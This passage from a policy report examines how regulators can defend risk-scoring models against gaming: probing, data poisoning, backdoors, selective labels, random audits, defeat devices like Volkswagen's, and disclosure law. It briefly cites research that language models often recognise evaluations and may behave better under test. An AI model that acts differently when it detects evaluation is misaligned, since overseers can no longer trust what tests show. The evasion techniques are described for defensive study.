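Delay helps the regulator because a party can't choose its next submission well until it knows the result of the last one. Delay can also hide what caused an alert. Chen and colleagues suggest banning accounts only at fixed points, such as after 64, 128 or 256 queries, so that a ban reveals little about which query was suspicious. The attacker can keep querying until the next fixed point and might need only half as many accounts. A supervisor could similarly send its letters in monthly batches, though honest applicants would also have to wait.

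Coarsening means giving less detail. A portal can show only "accepted" or "needs review" and withhold the score, as the IRS does with DIF scores, so that parties can't simply calculate the model's weights.

Coarsening protects less against an opponent who only wants to copy the model's behavior. *PRADA* reports that returning only labels instead of probabilities had almost no effect on how often a copy agreed with the original classifier, though it made the copy less useful for finding inputs that would fool the original. Mei and colleagues cite an attack that used only labels and still produced a copy with about 93% of the original's performance.

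### Refund fraud and linked returns

Identity thieves use other people's names and taxpayer numbers to file false returns and collect refunds, as TIGTA describes. They are hard to detect by monitoring individual accounts, because they can use a different stolen identity for each return. They also learn fairly quickly when a return has got through, because they receive the refund.

The IRS uses filters to flag suspicious tax returns, which it holds until it has verified the taxpayer's identity. The filters use features of confirmed identity thefts, including the income and withholding claimed and the taxpayer's age and filing history. CPA Practice Advisor (2023) reports that the IRS increased the number of filters from 168 in 2022 to 236 in 2023. The filters selected about 7.5 million returns in 2024 and 2025, according to TIGTA (2026). Journal of Accountancy's *IRS stops billions in identity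 theft refunds but needs data earlier* reports that $7 billion in fraudulent refunds was stopped in those years.

The IRS can also use account linking, which means looking for returns that share an address or a bank account and may therefore come from one thief using many names. This has been hard to do well. The IRS detected 4.1 million identity-theft returns in the 2013 filing season, according to Journal of Accountancy (2015), but TIGTA still thought the IRS could improve its tools for finding clusters of linked returns. TIGTA (2015) reported that the IRS had paid about $375 million in potentially fraudulent refunds, and recommended that the IRS keep evaluating its clustering filters. Some clusters are innocent, such as a family at one address, and a thief with enough bank accounts can avoid creating a cluster.

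Fraud filters can also have gaps that let returns through without any probing. Accounting Today's *TIGTA sees IRS's Security Summit partnership as key* describes how programming errors and a dollar tolerance let through 28,092 potentially fraudulent returns. The refunds averaged about $157, so the loss was small, but a thief who discovered such a tolerance could claim many small refunds.

The IRS shares leads and alerts in real time with state tax agencies, financial companies and the tax industry. A bank, for example, may notice that one person controls several accounts whose tax returns look unrelated. Tax Notes' *TIGTA Reviews IRS Efforts to Combat Tax-Related Identity Theft* says this partnership grew from 18 organisations in 2017 to 60 in 2018. The IRS estimates that it has protected almost $277.7 million since 2017, according to Accounting Today.

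There is less evidence that thieves deliberately test the filters. The tax blog Don't Mess With Taxes quotes John Koskinen, then head of the IRS, saying that criminals hoped to find "new ways to slip through our fraud filters". TIGTA's 2015 report also refers to constantly evolving patterns of theft. Both are consistent with probing, but also with thieves copying whatever worked last year. Small trial claims followed by a wave of larger ones with the same features would be better evidence, and the IRS could look for this pattern in its records.

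The filters also have a high cost for honest people. Taxpayer Advocate Service's *Fraud Detection Filters* (2019) reports false positive rates above 80% in some cases during the 2018 filing season, along with long processing times. (That is a share of the flagged returns, so it isn't comparable with the 0.1% in the image tests, which is a share of all ordinary images.)

### Probing that looks normal or leaves no trace

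Spreading queries over many identities weakens most of these defences. Lunghi and colleagues explain that a payment fraudster normally struggles to learn from a bank's answers, because investigators may block a card days after the system approved a payment, and the model keeps changing. A fraudster with enough cards could avoid both problems by using each one once. They call for research into how many cards a fraudster would need for this to be a realistic threat. Regulators could ask the same question about shell companies or clients of one adviser.

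Large honest users, by contrast, look suspicious. A tax software firm may submit thousands of similar test returns before each filing season, and a company may file nearly identical forms for 200 subsidiaries. At PRADA's false-alert rate of 0.6% per batch, an honest client that sent 6,000 queries would have about a 51% chance of at least one false alert, if the batches were independent. The regulator could give software firms a separate test system that checks the format and arithmetic of returns but contains no risk model. It could also compare large filers with others of similar size.

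Monitoring can't detect an opponent that sends no unusual queries. Mei and colleagues note that someone with enough data similar to the model's training data doesn't need queries to copy the model. A large accounting firm may be close to this position, because it has its clients' returns and knows which of them the tax authority audited. Public enforcement records could provide similar data for building a surrogate of another regulator's model.

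Chen and colleagues accept that their detector can't catch this, and recommend combining it with adversarial training. They tested such training against two attacks that were prepared on a surrogate and counted as successful if the model gave any wrong label. The training reduced one attack's success rate from 59% to 16% and the other's from 74% to 14%. But it also almost doubled the model's error rate on ordinary images, from 7.8% to 14.6%.

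### What to do after an alert

Li and colleagues prefer rejecting suspicious queries to banning accounts, because a false alert then does little harm to an honest user and an attacker can't escape by opening a new account. Mei and colleagues' system instead misleads attackers by returning a random label to any user it considers malicious.

Much of this is impractical for a regulator. A tax authority can't ban people who are legally required to file. If the alert was wrong, a deliberately false answer could lead an honest firm to go ahead with a transaction that the regulator had only pretended to clear.

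The regulator can instead stop giving that party instant answers and have an official handle its submissions, or ask for invoices or proof of identity. It can also change the threshold, or warn other agencies that may be dealing with the same group. None of these steps requires proof of wrongdoing. An alert doesn't provide that proof, because an adviser who tries several versions of a form may have broken no rule.

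The regulator should also examine what the party files next. If there is a record of the party probing the model earlier, investigators have a reason to review a filing that scores just below the threshold.

Probes are also useful for training, because they show which entries opponents are trying to change. Developers can add those changes to their simulated attacks, but they should check the probes first, since an opponent who expects developers to do this could send misleading probes to poison the model.

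## What can a regulator change besides the model?

An opponent can learn a threshold without probing for it, for instance from a former employee of the regulator. But it still has to get false information past the model, and the difficulty of that depends largely on where the inputs come from. A regulator can often choose different inputs, or test and punish firms differently, without changing the model's design.

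### Inputs that are hard to fake

| Input | Example | What faking it takes |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Self-reported text | An adviser's account of its conflicts of interest | Rewording a paragraph |
| Self-reported figures | A shop's expenses | A new number that fits the rest of the return |
| Third-party reports | Wages that an employer reports | An accomplice |
| Direct measurement | Exhaust gases from a car on the road | Interfering with the instrument |

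Text is the easiest input to fake, because a party can reword a disclosure without changing anything else, and a language model can write fifty versions in minutes. Using an accomplice is much harder and riskier, since he may want payment and could later reveal the scheme.

The best evidence on third-party reports comes from a Danish experiment on a representative sample of more than 40,000 individual taxpayers, analysed in *Unwilling or Unable to Cheat?* (Kleven, Knudsen and colleagues, 2011). The tax authority thoroughly audited a randomly chosen half of them. The auditors found that people had failed to declare around 40% of the income that no one else reported, but only about 0.3% of the income that an employer, bank or other third party also reported.

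The authority later sent some of the taxpayers letters warning of an audit. The letters raised the income that people reported themselves but not the income that third parties reported, which was already almost entirely correct. So Danes look honest mainly because third parties report most of their income, which leaves few chances to cheat.

American figures are similar. According to GAO's 2024 report *Tax Gap*, taxpayers misreport about 1% of income that third parties report in detail and about 55% of income with little or no such reporting. Misreported wages cost the government about $7 billion a year, and misreported income from one-owner businesses about $80 billion.

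These comparisons don't prove that a new reporting rule would cut a plumber's 55% to 1%. An employer with a payroll department reports wages, but the households that hire a plumber will never file a report about him. Firms that can no longer hide revenue may also claim higher expenses, as they did in Ecuador and the US. A new source of data helps most if it covers both sides of the calculation, or if the regulator watches the side it doesn't cover.

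### Traits that nobody can change

Engstrom and colleagues suggest relying on traits that parties can't readily change. A model that does this is hard to game but can be unfair. Suppose 15% of firms under three years old underpay their tax, compared with 5% of older firms. A model that relies on age will send auditors mostly to young firms, and 85 of every 100 young firms they visit will have paid their tax in full. An honest young firm can't reduce its risk of an audit by keeping better records and has to wait until it turns three.

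Unchangeable traits can also stand in for characteristics that the regulator has promised to ignore. The IRS says it does not consider race when it selects cases, but a study described by Fortune (2024) found that its algorithms selected Black taxpayers for audit at up to 4.7 times the rate of others. The study linked the gap to audits of the Earned Income Tax Credit, which supports workers on low to moderate incomes. Black taxpayers made 21% of the claims and faced 43% of the audits, so a Black claimant was about 2.8 times as likely as any other claimant to be audited. A model that relied on unchangeable traits could easily produce a similar gap, though these figures don't show that such traits caused this one.

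Some IRS models use a taxpayer's sex. Financial Planning's *IRS tax audits may show unintended racial, ethnic bias* reports that GAO found some risk scores in one selection program vary by sex.

A long record of accurate filing is a better input because honest firms can earn it and it can't be produced quickly by a dishonest one. However, it doesn't help new firms, and a dishonest buyer may be able to acquire an old company with a good record.

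### Learning from the parties it watches

Good inputs don't help much if the model learns the wrong patterns from them. Most of its training data comes from the parties it is supposed to catch, and some of those parties may try to corrupt that data.

Lunghi and colleagues think poisoning is extremely difficult in payment fraud, because fraudsters generally can't access the training data and even a large group of them makes only a tiny share of all transactions. Regulators have less protection, because firms know their filings may become training data, and in a small industry one adviser may prepare a large share of filings.

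A model that learns what is normal from unaudited returns, as some of the newer IRS models do, is the easiest to poison. Suppose 1,000 garages spend 30% of their revenue on parts, and then 300 of them, all clients of one adviser, start claiming 50%. The average rises to 36%, so the false claims now look 14 points too high instead of 20. If the authority compares each garage with the median rather than the average, the expected figure stays at 30% as long as fewer than half of the garages cheat. The authority could also limit how much any one adviser's clients count in training.

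Lunghi and colleagues also describe backdoors. An attacker plants examples with an unusual feature in the training data, and the model works normally except on cases that contain that feature. A corporate group could try this by filing accurate returns with the same odd but harmless entry for years, until the model associates the entry with honesty, and then cheating on returns that include it. This attack is much harder against a model trained only on random audits, because the group can't choose which of its returns the auditors will examine.

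Training on audit results also causes a problem even when no one is trying to beat the model, because the authority learns the truth only about the parties it inspected, and the model helped choose them. Statisticians call this the selective labels problem.

Suppose a fifth of builders and a fifth of restaurants cheat, and an authority starts with 60 audits of builders and 40 of restaurants. It finds about 12 cheating builders and 8 cheating restaurants. If it moves ten audits a year to the trade that produced more cases, it will be auditing only builders after four years. Half of the restaurants could then be cheating without any of them appearing in the authority's new data. The authority could have avoided this by comparing the rate of cheating, which was the same in both trades, instead of the number of cases. But it can calculate a rate for restaurants only while it still audits some.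 A restaurant owner can exploit the gap without understanding the model, just by noticing that auditors have stopped visiting restaurants.

### What random audits add

Even if random audits deter no one, they show the authority what is happening among parties its model would have ignored. The IRS's National Research Program groups returns by characteristics such as income and draws a random sample from each group. Examiners check these returns almost line by line, while ordinary audits concentrate on particular issues.

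The IRS fits DIF only to these audits, so DIF's past selections can't distort its training data (Henderson, Chugg and colleagues, 2022, *Integrating Reward Maximization and Population Estimation*).

The researchers, some of whom worked at the IRS, used the program's results from 2006 to 2014 to compare ways of choosing audits. In each simulated year, each method picked 600 returns from more than 10,000. It received the audit results a year later, as a real authority might, and retrained its model on them. It also had to estimate the average underpayment among all taxpayers.

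| Selection method | Extra tax found | Audits that found less than $200 | Bias in the estimate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All random | $12.7 million | 53.1% | 1.5% |
| Highest predicted underpayment | $43.6 million | 36.5% | 16.4% |
| Same, with 10% of audits random | $41.3 million | 38.3% | 6.1% |
| Random, weighted towards higher risk | $41.5 million | 37.6% | 0.4% |

Choosing every audit at random found less than a third as much tax as following the model, and led to more audits of people who owed almost nothing. But choosing only a tenth of the audits at random reduced revenue by about 5%, a difference small enough to be due to chance, and removed more than half of the bias.

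The method in the last row sorts returns into bins by predicted risk. It draws more often from the riskier bins, but every return has some chance of selection. The authority then corrects for the uneven chances by dividing each result by the chance that it would select that return:

estimated average = (1/N) × sum of (underpayment found ÷ chance of selection)

Here N is the number of returns in the population. Suppose there are 100 risky returns, which underpay by $8,000 on average, and 900 ordinary ones, which underpay by $500. The authority audits half of the risky returns and 5% of the ordinary ones. The average underpayment across its 95 audits is about $4,450, which is far too high. The formula gives ($400,000 ÷ 0.5 + $22,500 ÷ 0.05) ÷ 1,000, or $1,250, which is the true average for the population.

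The weighted method's estimates are right on average but imprecise. Their standard deviation across runs was 31%, about twice that of a fully random sample, because a few results from the low-risk bins carry heavy weight. Henderson and colleagues also did not include the effect of audit policy on evasion. If taxpayers could have adapted, the method that always followed the model would probably have done worse, because they could have learned what it overlooked.

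The IRS has been cutting its research program to save money. GAO reports that the sample fell from 45,000 returns for 2001 to about 14,200 for 2015 and 4,000 for 2021. Since the 2020 tax year, the IRS has used only AI-assisted methods to choose the sample. It picked 2,500 of the 2021 returns because an audit was likely to change the tax substantially. Only the other 1,500 came from a random draw that gave every return a chance, and that draw favoured returns that might reveal unfamiliar kinds of misreporting.

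Suppose one return in 1,000 uses a new scheme. A simple random sample of 45,000 would contain about 45 examples, enough to start training a model. A sample of 1,500 would contain one or two on average, and would have a 22% chance of containing none. Sampling unfamiliar returns more heavily improves the odds of finding some schemes, but not one that an adviser has designed to look ordinary.

Even random audits miss some violations. The IRS estimates that its examiners miss nearly half of all individual underreporting. It gets this figure by comparing each examiner's results with those of a hypothetical best examiner, so the estimate leaves out any scheme that every examiner misses. In a pilot on people with incomes above $30 million, specialists in very wealthy taxpayers generally identified different issues than the random-audit examiners did. A regulator could therefore have a specialist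 check some of the audits that found no problems before training a model on them.

### When to retrain

Some agencies retrain their models far too rarely. GAO found that the IRS had not updated the risk scores in the program whose scores vary by sex since 2001, according to Financial Planning. GAO also found that the IRS had no written plan for when to update the models that choose its research sample. In that report and two others on how the IRS selects and carries out audits, GAO made 16 recommendations, two of which the IRS had implemented by December 2025, according to GAO.

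Yearly model updates suit annual tax returns, but a market supervisor may need them every few weeks. Events such as a leak, a new tax form or a cluster of scores just below the threshold should also prompt an early review. Random audits give the most useful warning, because they show what share of the cheats the model would have caught.

Suppose random audits find 300 serious underpayers a year. Last year the model had scored 120 of them (40%) above the threshold, and this year only 90 (30%). A drop that large would happen by chance only about once in 100 times, so the model has probably got worse. If the audits had found only 30 underpayers a year, a drop from 12 to nine could easily be chance. A small research program therefore also delays the discovery that parties have learned to beat the model.

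Before replacing a model, the regulator can run the old and new versions on the same returns. Suppose each selects 1,000 returns for audit and they agree on 800. The regulator should compare audit results for the 200 that only the old version chose with those for the 200 that only the new one chose, since the shared 800 can't show which version is better. It should also test both versions on old schemes, in case the new one no longer detects them.

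The IRS did something similar with its research program. For the 2019 tax year, it chose 4,000 returns by the traditional method and 4,000 with AI. But it dropped the traditional method before it had the results, and it had set no targets for judging whether the AI method was better. Engstrom and colleagues recommend a more permanent comparison, in which the agency sets aside a random share of cases for officials to decide without the model. This can also show whether officials who use the model on the other cases have started to defer to it too much.

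Retraining too often has its own risks. In Björkegren and colleagues' simulation, the policymaker kept switching between bad models because people adapted after every update. Each update can also reveal something about the model. Suppose an adviser has 1,000 clients whose returns barely change from year to year, and the tax authority normally audits 20 of them. After an update it audits 40, and 25 of the 40 claim a home office, which few of the other clients do. Without submitting any test returns, the adviser can infer that the updated model is probably more likely to flag home-office claims.

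The regulator can make it harder for parties to learn about the model by changing several things at once. Random audits also help, because an adviser can't tell which audits came from the model. But keeping an outdated model just to avoid giving away information would usually be worse, since parties continue to learn about a model that stays the same.

### Tests that their subject can recognise

A regulator can still get the wrong answer from direct measurements if the subject knows when they are taken. Volkswagen's diesel cars are the most expensive example.

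US regulators tested new cars in a laboratory, on rollers, following a published schedule of speeds. Volkswagen's software, a type engineers call a defeat device, recognised the test from the steering wheel's position, the car's speed, the engine's running time and the air pressure. It switched the emission controls fully on during the test and reduced them on the road, where the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides, according to the EPA's September 2015 notice of violation.

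The people who discovered the fraud were not looking for it. The International Council on Clean Transportation, a research group, paid engineers at West Virginia University to measure the emissions of three diesel cars in ordinary driving. The engineers fitted the cars with portable instruments and drove them around California, taking one as far as Seattle. Two of the cars were Volkswagens. Both passed in the laboratory, but on the road one emitted 15 to 35 times the limit for nitrogen oxides and the other five to 20 times. The third car, from another manufacturer, mostly stayed within the limit.

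High emissions on the road did not prove cheating, because a steep hill or a faulty part can also cause them. Volkswagen blamed technical problems and recalled the cars for a software update. California's regulator tested the updated cars and still found high emissions. The company admitted using a defeat device only after regulators refused to approve its 2016 models. The defeat device software was in about 11 million cars worldwide.

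The EPA then told manufacturers that it might test any car under conditions drivers could reasonably expect in normal use, without saying which conditions it would choose. From 2017 the European Union required road tests for new models in addition to the laboratory test. In 2020 it also gave the European Commission power to check cars already on sale and fine manufacturers up to €30,000 per car.

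A car's software could still recognise a published road test, for example from the weight of the instruments or a characteristic route. Unannounced checks of customers' cars are harder to recognise, and the manufacturer can't prepare a special vehicle for them. A bank supervisor could get a similar benefit by measuring balance sheets on dates it announces only afterwards.

Official tests of AI models face the same difficulty, because a model that recognises a test may behave better than it does in use. In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, Needham and colleagues (2025) showed models 1,000 prompts and transcripts, some from tests and some from real use, and asked how likely each was to be a test. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored 0.83 and people scored 0.92, on a scale where guessing gives 0.5 and perfect sorting gives 1.

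### Penalties for the manipulation itself

US law bans defeat devices themselves, so the EPA did not have to prove how much harm each Volkswagen had done. Similarly, a tax authority could penalise a firm for falsifying entries to avoid selection for audit, on top of the penalty for the unpaid tax. This extra penalty would not give past offenders more reason to hide, as a heavier fine for the underlying offence would.

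Suppose an audit would cost a dishonest firm $120,000, and manipulating its return cuts the chance of an audit from 40% to 20%. The manipulation saves the firm $24,000 on average. If auditors can prove manipulation in half of their audits of such firms, the extra penalty for manipulation has to be $240,000 to cancel the gain, because the firm has a 10% chance of paying it.

If a better manipulation cuts the chance of an audit to 5% and saves the firm $42,000, the penalty has to be $1.68 million to deter it. Penalties therefore work worst against the most skilful opponents, unless the regulator has another way of finding them. Penalties can also frighten honest firms if the rule doesn't clearly separate falsifying an entry from choosing between two lawful ones.

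A penalty for manipulation often requires proof of intent, which a model's score can't provide. Investigators need drafts, messages or computer code, which they usually get through a search or from somebody inside the firm.

### Whistleblowers and investigators

An insider can report a scheme that leaves no trace in any filing. KPMG's leadership learned from someone inside the firm that staff had obtained the confidential lists of audits due for inspection. No model that scored the audit files would have detected the scheme, because the revised files looked better than the originals.

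*Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (Dyck, Morse and Zingales, 2010) examines 216 cases of alleged fraud at large US companies. Employees revealed 17% of them, more than the SEC (7%) or the companies' auditors (10%). In health care, where US law often gives whistleblowers a share of the money the government recovers, employees revealed 41% of the cases, compared with 14% in other industries. The industries differ in other ways, but the gap suggests that rewards matter. The SEC now pays whistleblowers 10% to 30% of the money it collects in large cases.

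A scheme is also more likely to be exposed when more people know about it. If each insider has an independent 2% chance of reporting it in a given year, a scheme with 50 insiders has a 64% chance of exposure that year, while one with three has a 6% chance. Whistleblowers are therefore most useful against large organisations, which are also best able to study a regulator's model. They are less useful against someone who works alone, such as a plumber who takes cash, because only an unhappy customer is likely to report him. Automation could make whistleblowers less useful against large organisations too, if one person with good software can do what used to take a department.

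Investigators can notice things that the model has no input for. According to GAO, IRS staff recently identified a new type of risk in a deduction for business income while reviewing returns to decide which to audit. They found it sooner than completed audits would have, because audits can take several years. An investigator can also visit a restaurant that reports 20 customers a day and count the tables to check whether that number is plausible.

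Investigators who only review a model's output will find few new schemes. GAO describes officials' role this way for most of the IRS's AI tools for compliance and fraud. An agency can reserve some of its investigators' time for leads of their own, from tips, newspapers or a hunch about a trade that has become suspiciously quiet.

The agency can add the cases its investigators find to the training data, with a label showing how each was found. Without that label, developers might treat a handful of cases from one investigator's hunch as a random sample, and the model would learn to flag whichever trade that investigator distrusted.

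## How far does the law let a regulator hide or randomise its model?

A regulator that hides its model, or leaves part of a decision to chance, makes the decision harder to contest. Suppose an agency refuses a firm a licence because its model flagged a large entry for consulting fees. If the agency gives this reason, the firm can produce invoices to show the fees were genuine, but its accountant can also advise other clients to record such fees under another heading. If the agency gives no reason, such entries remain useful to the model, but an honest firm can't correct the mistake.

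Cofone and Strandburg observe that officials who refuse disclosure because parties might game the model rarely explain how the harm from disclosure compares with its benefits. Courts and legislatures have had to make that comparison instead, and their decisions depend largely on what the agency does with a high score.

### Selecting a case and deciding it

A model that selects tax returns for audit only starts an inquiry. If the auditor finds $20,000 of undeclared income in the taxpayer's bank statements, the tax bill is based on those statements, and the taxpayer can dispute it without knowing the score. But when an agency stops a benefit or refuses a licence because of a score, the person can't dispute the decision without learning something about the model.

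Some agencies blur the line between selecting a case and deciding it. The IRS's identity-theft filters only select returns for checking, but an honest taxpayer may wait months for a refund as a result. When an official approves every alert, the model's output also effectively becomes the decision. A regulator that wants the law's more generous treatment of selection models should therefore limit the burden of selection on honest parties and let its staff overrule the score.

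### What US agencies may withhold

The Freedom of Information Act lets anyone request records from a US federal agency. Its exemption 7(E) covers records compiled for law enforcement, including civil enforcement. It protects techniques and procedures for investigations, and also guidelines whose release could reasonably be expected to help people get around the law. (The DIF score has a statute of its own.)

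In *Lowenstein v. Department of Homeland Security* (2010), a federal appeals court in New York used tax examples to distinguish guidelines from techniques. An instruction to prosecute only people who evade more than $100,000 is a guideline, while advice to audit cash businesses with particular care, because they cheat more often, is a technique. The court required proof of a risk of circumvention only for guidelines. On that reading, a model's threshold looks like a guideline and its inputs look like techniques, so an agency could withhold the inputs more easily, even though the threshold is usually the part most worth hiding. The federal appeals court in Washington, D.C. applies the circumvention test to both.

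An agency doesn't have to show much risk to withhold a record. In *Mayer Brown v. IRS* (2009), a law firm wanted the IRS's guidelines for settling disputes over a type of tax shelter. The federal appeals court in Washington said the agency only had to explain logically how releasing them might create a risk that people would get around the law. But an agency must release any part of a record that it can reasonably separate from the protected part, and a judge may read the record privately to check the agency's claim. An agency might therefore have to release its model's error rates even if it can withhold the weights.

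Police forces have stretched the gaming argument much further. Cofone and Strandburg quote a Baltimore County police spokesperson who would not even disclose the legal requirements for using a device that tracks mobile phones. New York's police resisted giving a court their data on street searches because it would reveal where and how often they stopped people. Some of that information might help a criminal, but without it nobody could show that the police were stopping people unlawfully.

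### Challenging the choice of target

A firm that objects only to being selected will usually fail in a US court. In *Heckler v. Chaney* (1985), the Supreme Court presumed that judges can't review an agency's decision not to take enforcement action, because such decisions involve priorities and limited staff. In *United States v. Powell* (1964), it held that the IRS doesn't need probable cause to demand a taxpayer's records, but the inquiry must have a legitimate purpose and the records must be relevant to it. The taxpayer normally has to wait for the audit to end and then dispute the result.

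There is an exception for discrimination, but it is hard to use. Under *United States v. Armstrong* (1996), defendants who claim that prosecutors selected them by race must produce some evidence that similar people of other races were not prosecuted before they can obtain the government's documents. A taxpayer who faced the same requirement would rarely have such evidence about a secret model. The researchers who found that the IRS audited Black taxpayers more often had access to confidential tax data.

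American judges are stricter when a secret score decides an outcome. Houston's school district rated teachers with a private company's secret formula and could dismiss those with low ratings. Teachers could not check their scores. In 2017 a federal judge let their due process claim go to trial. He suggested that the proper remedy was to overturn the policy and leave the company's trade secrets intact. Under that remedy, a regulator could keep its model secret but would have to stop using it for those decisions.

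### When must the public have a say?

US agencies must normally publish a proposed rule and invite comments, but rules of agency procedure and statements of policy are exempt. Two cases from the federal appeals court in Washington, DC, bear on whether a selection model is exempt. In *American Hospital Association v. Bowen* (1987), the health department had told its contractors which kinds of hospital treatment to review most closely. The court treated those instructions as an enforcement plan, which didn't need public comment.

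In *Chamber of Commerce v. Department of Labor* (1999), the court reached the opposite result. The workplace safety agency planned to inspect about 12,500 workplaces in relatively dangerous industries, but offered employers a 70% to 90% lower chance of inspection if they adopted a safety programme that went beyond their legal duties. The court struck the plan down because it pressed employers to do something the law didn't require, and the agency therefore should have sought public comment first.

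A secret audit model puts little pressure of this kind on firms, because they don't know what it rewards. A regulator that publishes its criteria and promises fewer inspections to firms that meet them is more likely to need public comment. The same is true of a regulator whose model directly sets an obligation, and banks raised the lack of public comment in their lawsuit over the Fed's stress tests.

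An agency can consult the public without including its model's weights in the proposal, by asking for comments on what the model is meant to predict, which data it uses and how many false alerts are tolerable. Karanicolas regards publishing risk assessments as a minimum, but warns that openness does not produce accountability unless the public can influence what the agency does.

### The Dutch system that kept its model from the court

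The Netherlands used the SyRI system to look for fraud involving benefits, allowances and taxes. It combined separate agencies' data about the same people and scored those people. According to Leiden University's *Risk profiling act SyRI off the table* (2020), the highest scores were labelled "worth investigating". The responsible agency then received the data and the score, and could search its records, visit the person's home or hold a hearing to prepare sanctions.

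In 2020, the Hague District Court ruled that the law behind SyRI violated Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights, which protects private life and the home and requires a fair balance between the public interest and the intrusion. The Dutch judiciary's summary, *SyRI legislation in breach of European Convention on Human Rights* (de Rechtspraak), describes the use of SyRI as insufficiently transparent and verifiable. *Social Welfare, Risk Profiling and Fundamental Rights* (Appelman, Ó Fathaigh and van Hoboken, 2021) adds that the court found too few safeguards for privacy.

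The government argued that people could adjust their conduct if they knew how the model worked. Human Rights Watch (2020) reports that the court was not persuaded that the authorities had to keep this secret. The government also hadn't given the judges verifiable information about the model, so they could not check its assurances.

SyRI was a selection model, so a European regulator can't assume that selection alone is harmless. The ruling doesn't require regulators to publish every weight. A regulator would be in a stronger position if it showed the model to judges or an independent inspector and told the people affected which data it used. The ruling came from one district court, concerned one country's legislation and doesn't bind courts elsewhere.

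### Passenger data and self-learning criteria

*Ligue des droits humains* (2022), a judgment of the Court of Justice of the European Union, deals more directly with the design of a model. An EU directive requires airlines to send passenger data to a national unit, which looks for possible terrorists and serious criminals. The unit compares the data with lists of wanted people and with "pre-determined criteria", and its staff then review each match. A Belgian human rights association challenged the national law that implemented the directive. The court upheld the directive, but only on a narrow reading of the powers it gives.

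They accepted that a country may screen every passenger on flights into or out of the EU, because exempting some groups or places of origin would give criminals a way to avoid the checks. But they limited several other defences against evasion.

The judges held that the word "pre-determined" rules out machine learning that can change its criteria or their weights without human intervention or review. They also said that if nobody can tell why a program flagged a passenger, the passenger may be unable to appeal effectively. Verfassungsblog (2023) calls the passage ambiguous and suggests it may allow machine learning to help set the criteria, under very strict conditions. On that reading, developers could train a model against simulated opponents, and officials could approve a fixed version before use. The concern about appeals would still apply if officials couldn't explain the model's matches.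 A model that updated itself on each day's passengers would clearly be unlawful.

The ruling also requires the unit to review its criteria regularly, taking into account changing circumstances and the number of false alerts. Retraining on a schedule, with a person approving each version, fits this requirement.

The Court of Justice of the European Union held that authorities may withhold the criteria and the program during the administrative procedure, but must let the person understand how these work well enough to decide whether to sue. If the person sues, the court must have an opportunity to examine the criteria and how the program operates. The person must have the same opportunity, except where State security is at stake. A determined opponent with a plausible claim might therefore see the criteria, and a unit that expects this should be able to replace them.

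This directive leaves little room for randomising. The criteria must target people who might reasonably be suspected, and staff may pass on a match only if their review gives grounds for reasonable suspicion. A passenger picked at random would not meet that test.

The criteria also can't rely on race, religion, health or other protected characteristics, even through neutral wording that puts people with those characteristics at a particular disadvantage. The judges pointed instead to how people behave when preparing and making a journey. Behaviour is a fairer basis for suspicion than identity, but it is much easier for a smuggler to change, for example by booking a ticket differently.

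This judgment interprets one directive, which doesn't cover ordinary tax models. Its reasoning about effective appeals may apply more widely, because the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights guarantees a remedy wherever national authorities apply EU law.

### How much can an explanation give away?

A mobile phone company in Austria refused a woman a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment had found her not creditworthy. The credit agency behind the assessment claimed its method was a trade secret. It told her that it had given certain social and demographic data "equal weighting", and the score it sent her suggested that her credit was very good. An expert appointed by the Vienna court thought the agency should disclose the formula, the value it gave her on each factor and a list of other scores from the surrounding year.

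In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the Court of Justice of the European Union held that a woman whose credit had been assessed automatically had a right to an explanation under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law. The credit agency must explain, concisely and intelligibly, the procedure and principles it actually applied to her data. Giving her a complex formula would not satisfy this duty, because she could not be expected to understand it. The court suggested that it might be enough to tell her how far a change in her data would have led to a different result.

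That kind of explanation can reveal the model's weights. Suppose a tax model adds up weighted entries, and the authority tells a firm that it would have avoided an audit with $10,000 less in expenses, or with a $2,000 smaller mismatch with its suppliers' records. The firm can tell that a dollar of mismatch counts five times as much as a dollar of expenses. If the explanation gives such a figure for every entry, the firm can calculate all the relative weights and the threshold for an audit without submitting any test returns. A regulator could instead give figures for only a few entries that are hard to fake, and state them in broad bands.

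The Court of Justice of the European Union also rejected an Austrian rule that generally denied access whenever it would reveal a business secret. A company that claims such a secret must show the information to the data protection authority or the court, which then decides how much of it the person requesting access may see. A contractor that builds a regulator's model therefore can't block all access to the model by calling it confidential.

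This ruling will not fully apply to many regulators. The right to this explanation concerns decisions that are made solely by automated means and have legal or similarly serious effects, so it may not cover an audit that an official decides to open. However, in a 2023 case about the credit bureau SCHUFA, the same Court treated a score itself as the decision if a lender "draws strongly" on it, so having an official merely approve the model's output may not be enough to avoid the requirement. The GDPR also protects people, not companies, so it does not cover most of the parties that a market supervisor or central bank deals with.

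A regulator that refuses to explain a decision because it fears gaming can't rely on trade secrecy, so it needs another legal basis. The GDPR lets legislatures restrict the right to an explanation for purposes such as taxation and regulatory inspections, but the restriction must be necessary, proportionate and respect the essence of the right. A law that lets regulators withhold only weights and thresholds is more likely to pass this test than one that lets them withhold everything about a model.

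### What the EU's AI Act covers

The AI Act sorts systems by risk and puts the heaviest ordinary duties on those it calls high-risk. Its rules for tax authorities are lighter than many readers would expect.

| System | Treatment |
| --- | --- |
| Predicts whether a person will commit a crime solely from profiling or personality traits | Banned since February 2025 |
| Helps police profile people while investigating crimes | High-risk |
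| Helps an authority decide who is eligible for essential benefits | High-risk |
| Serves a tax or customs authority's administrative proceedings | Not high-risk as law enforcement, according to the Act's preamble |

The preamble also explains that the ban doesn't cover tools that use suspicious transactions to assess the likelihood of fraud by firms. The same fraud model could move to a different row if a tax authority handed it to criminal investigators, or if a benefits agency used its score to stop payments.

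The Act's high-risk duties were due to apply from August 2026. The National Law Review reported in July 2026 that an amending law, the Digital Omnibus, had delayed them to 2 December 2027 for uses such as policing and benefits, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products.

These duties support some defences and limit others. A high-risk system must, where appropriate, have measures against poisoning and against inputs designed to fool it, so an agency that ignored gaming could break the law. Police systems are listed in a part of the EU's register that the public can't read. But a person seriously affected by a decision based on a high-risk system can generally ask for an explanation of the system's role.

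### Is it lawful to choose by chance?

American law generally allows random inspections. In *United States v. Flagg* (1980), a federal appeals court enforced a demand for the records of a taxpayer whom the IRS had picked at random for a research audit. In *Marshall v. Barlow's* (1978), the Supreme Court required workplace inspectors to get a warrant if the owner refused them entry. The Court said they could get one without suspecting the business of a violation, by showing that they had chosen it under a general plan based on neutral criteria.

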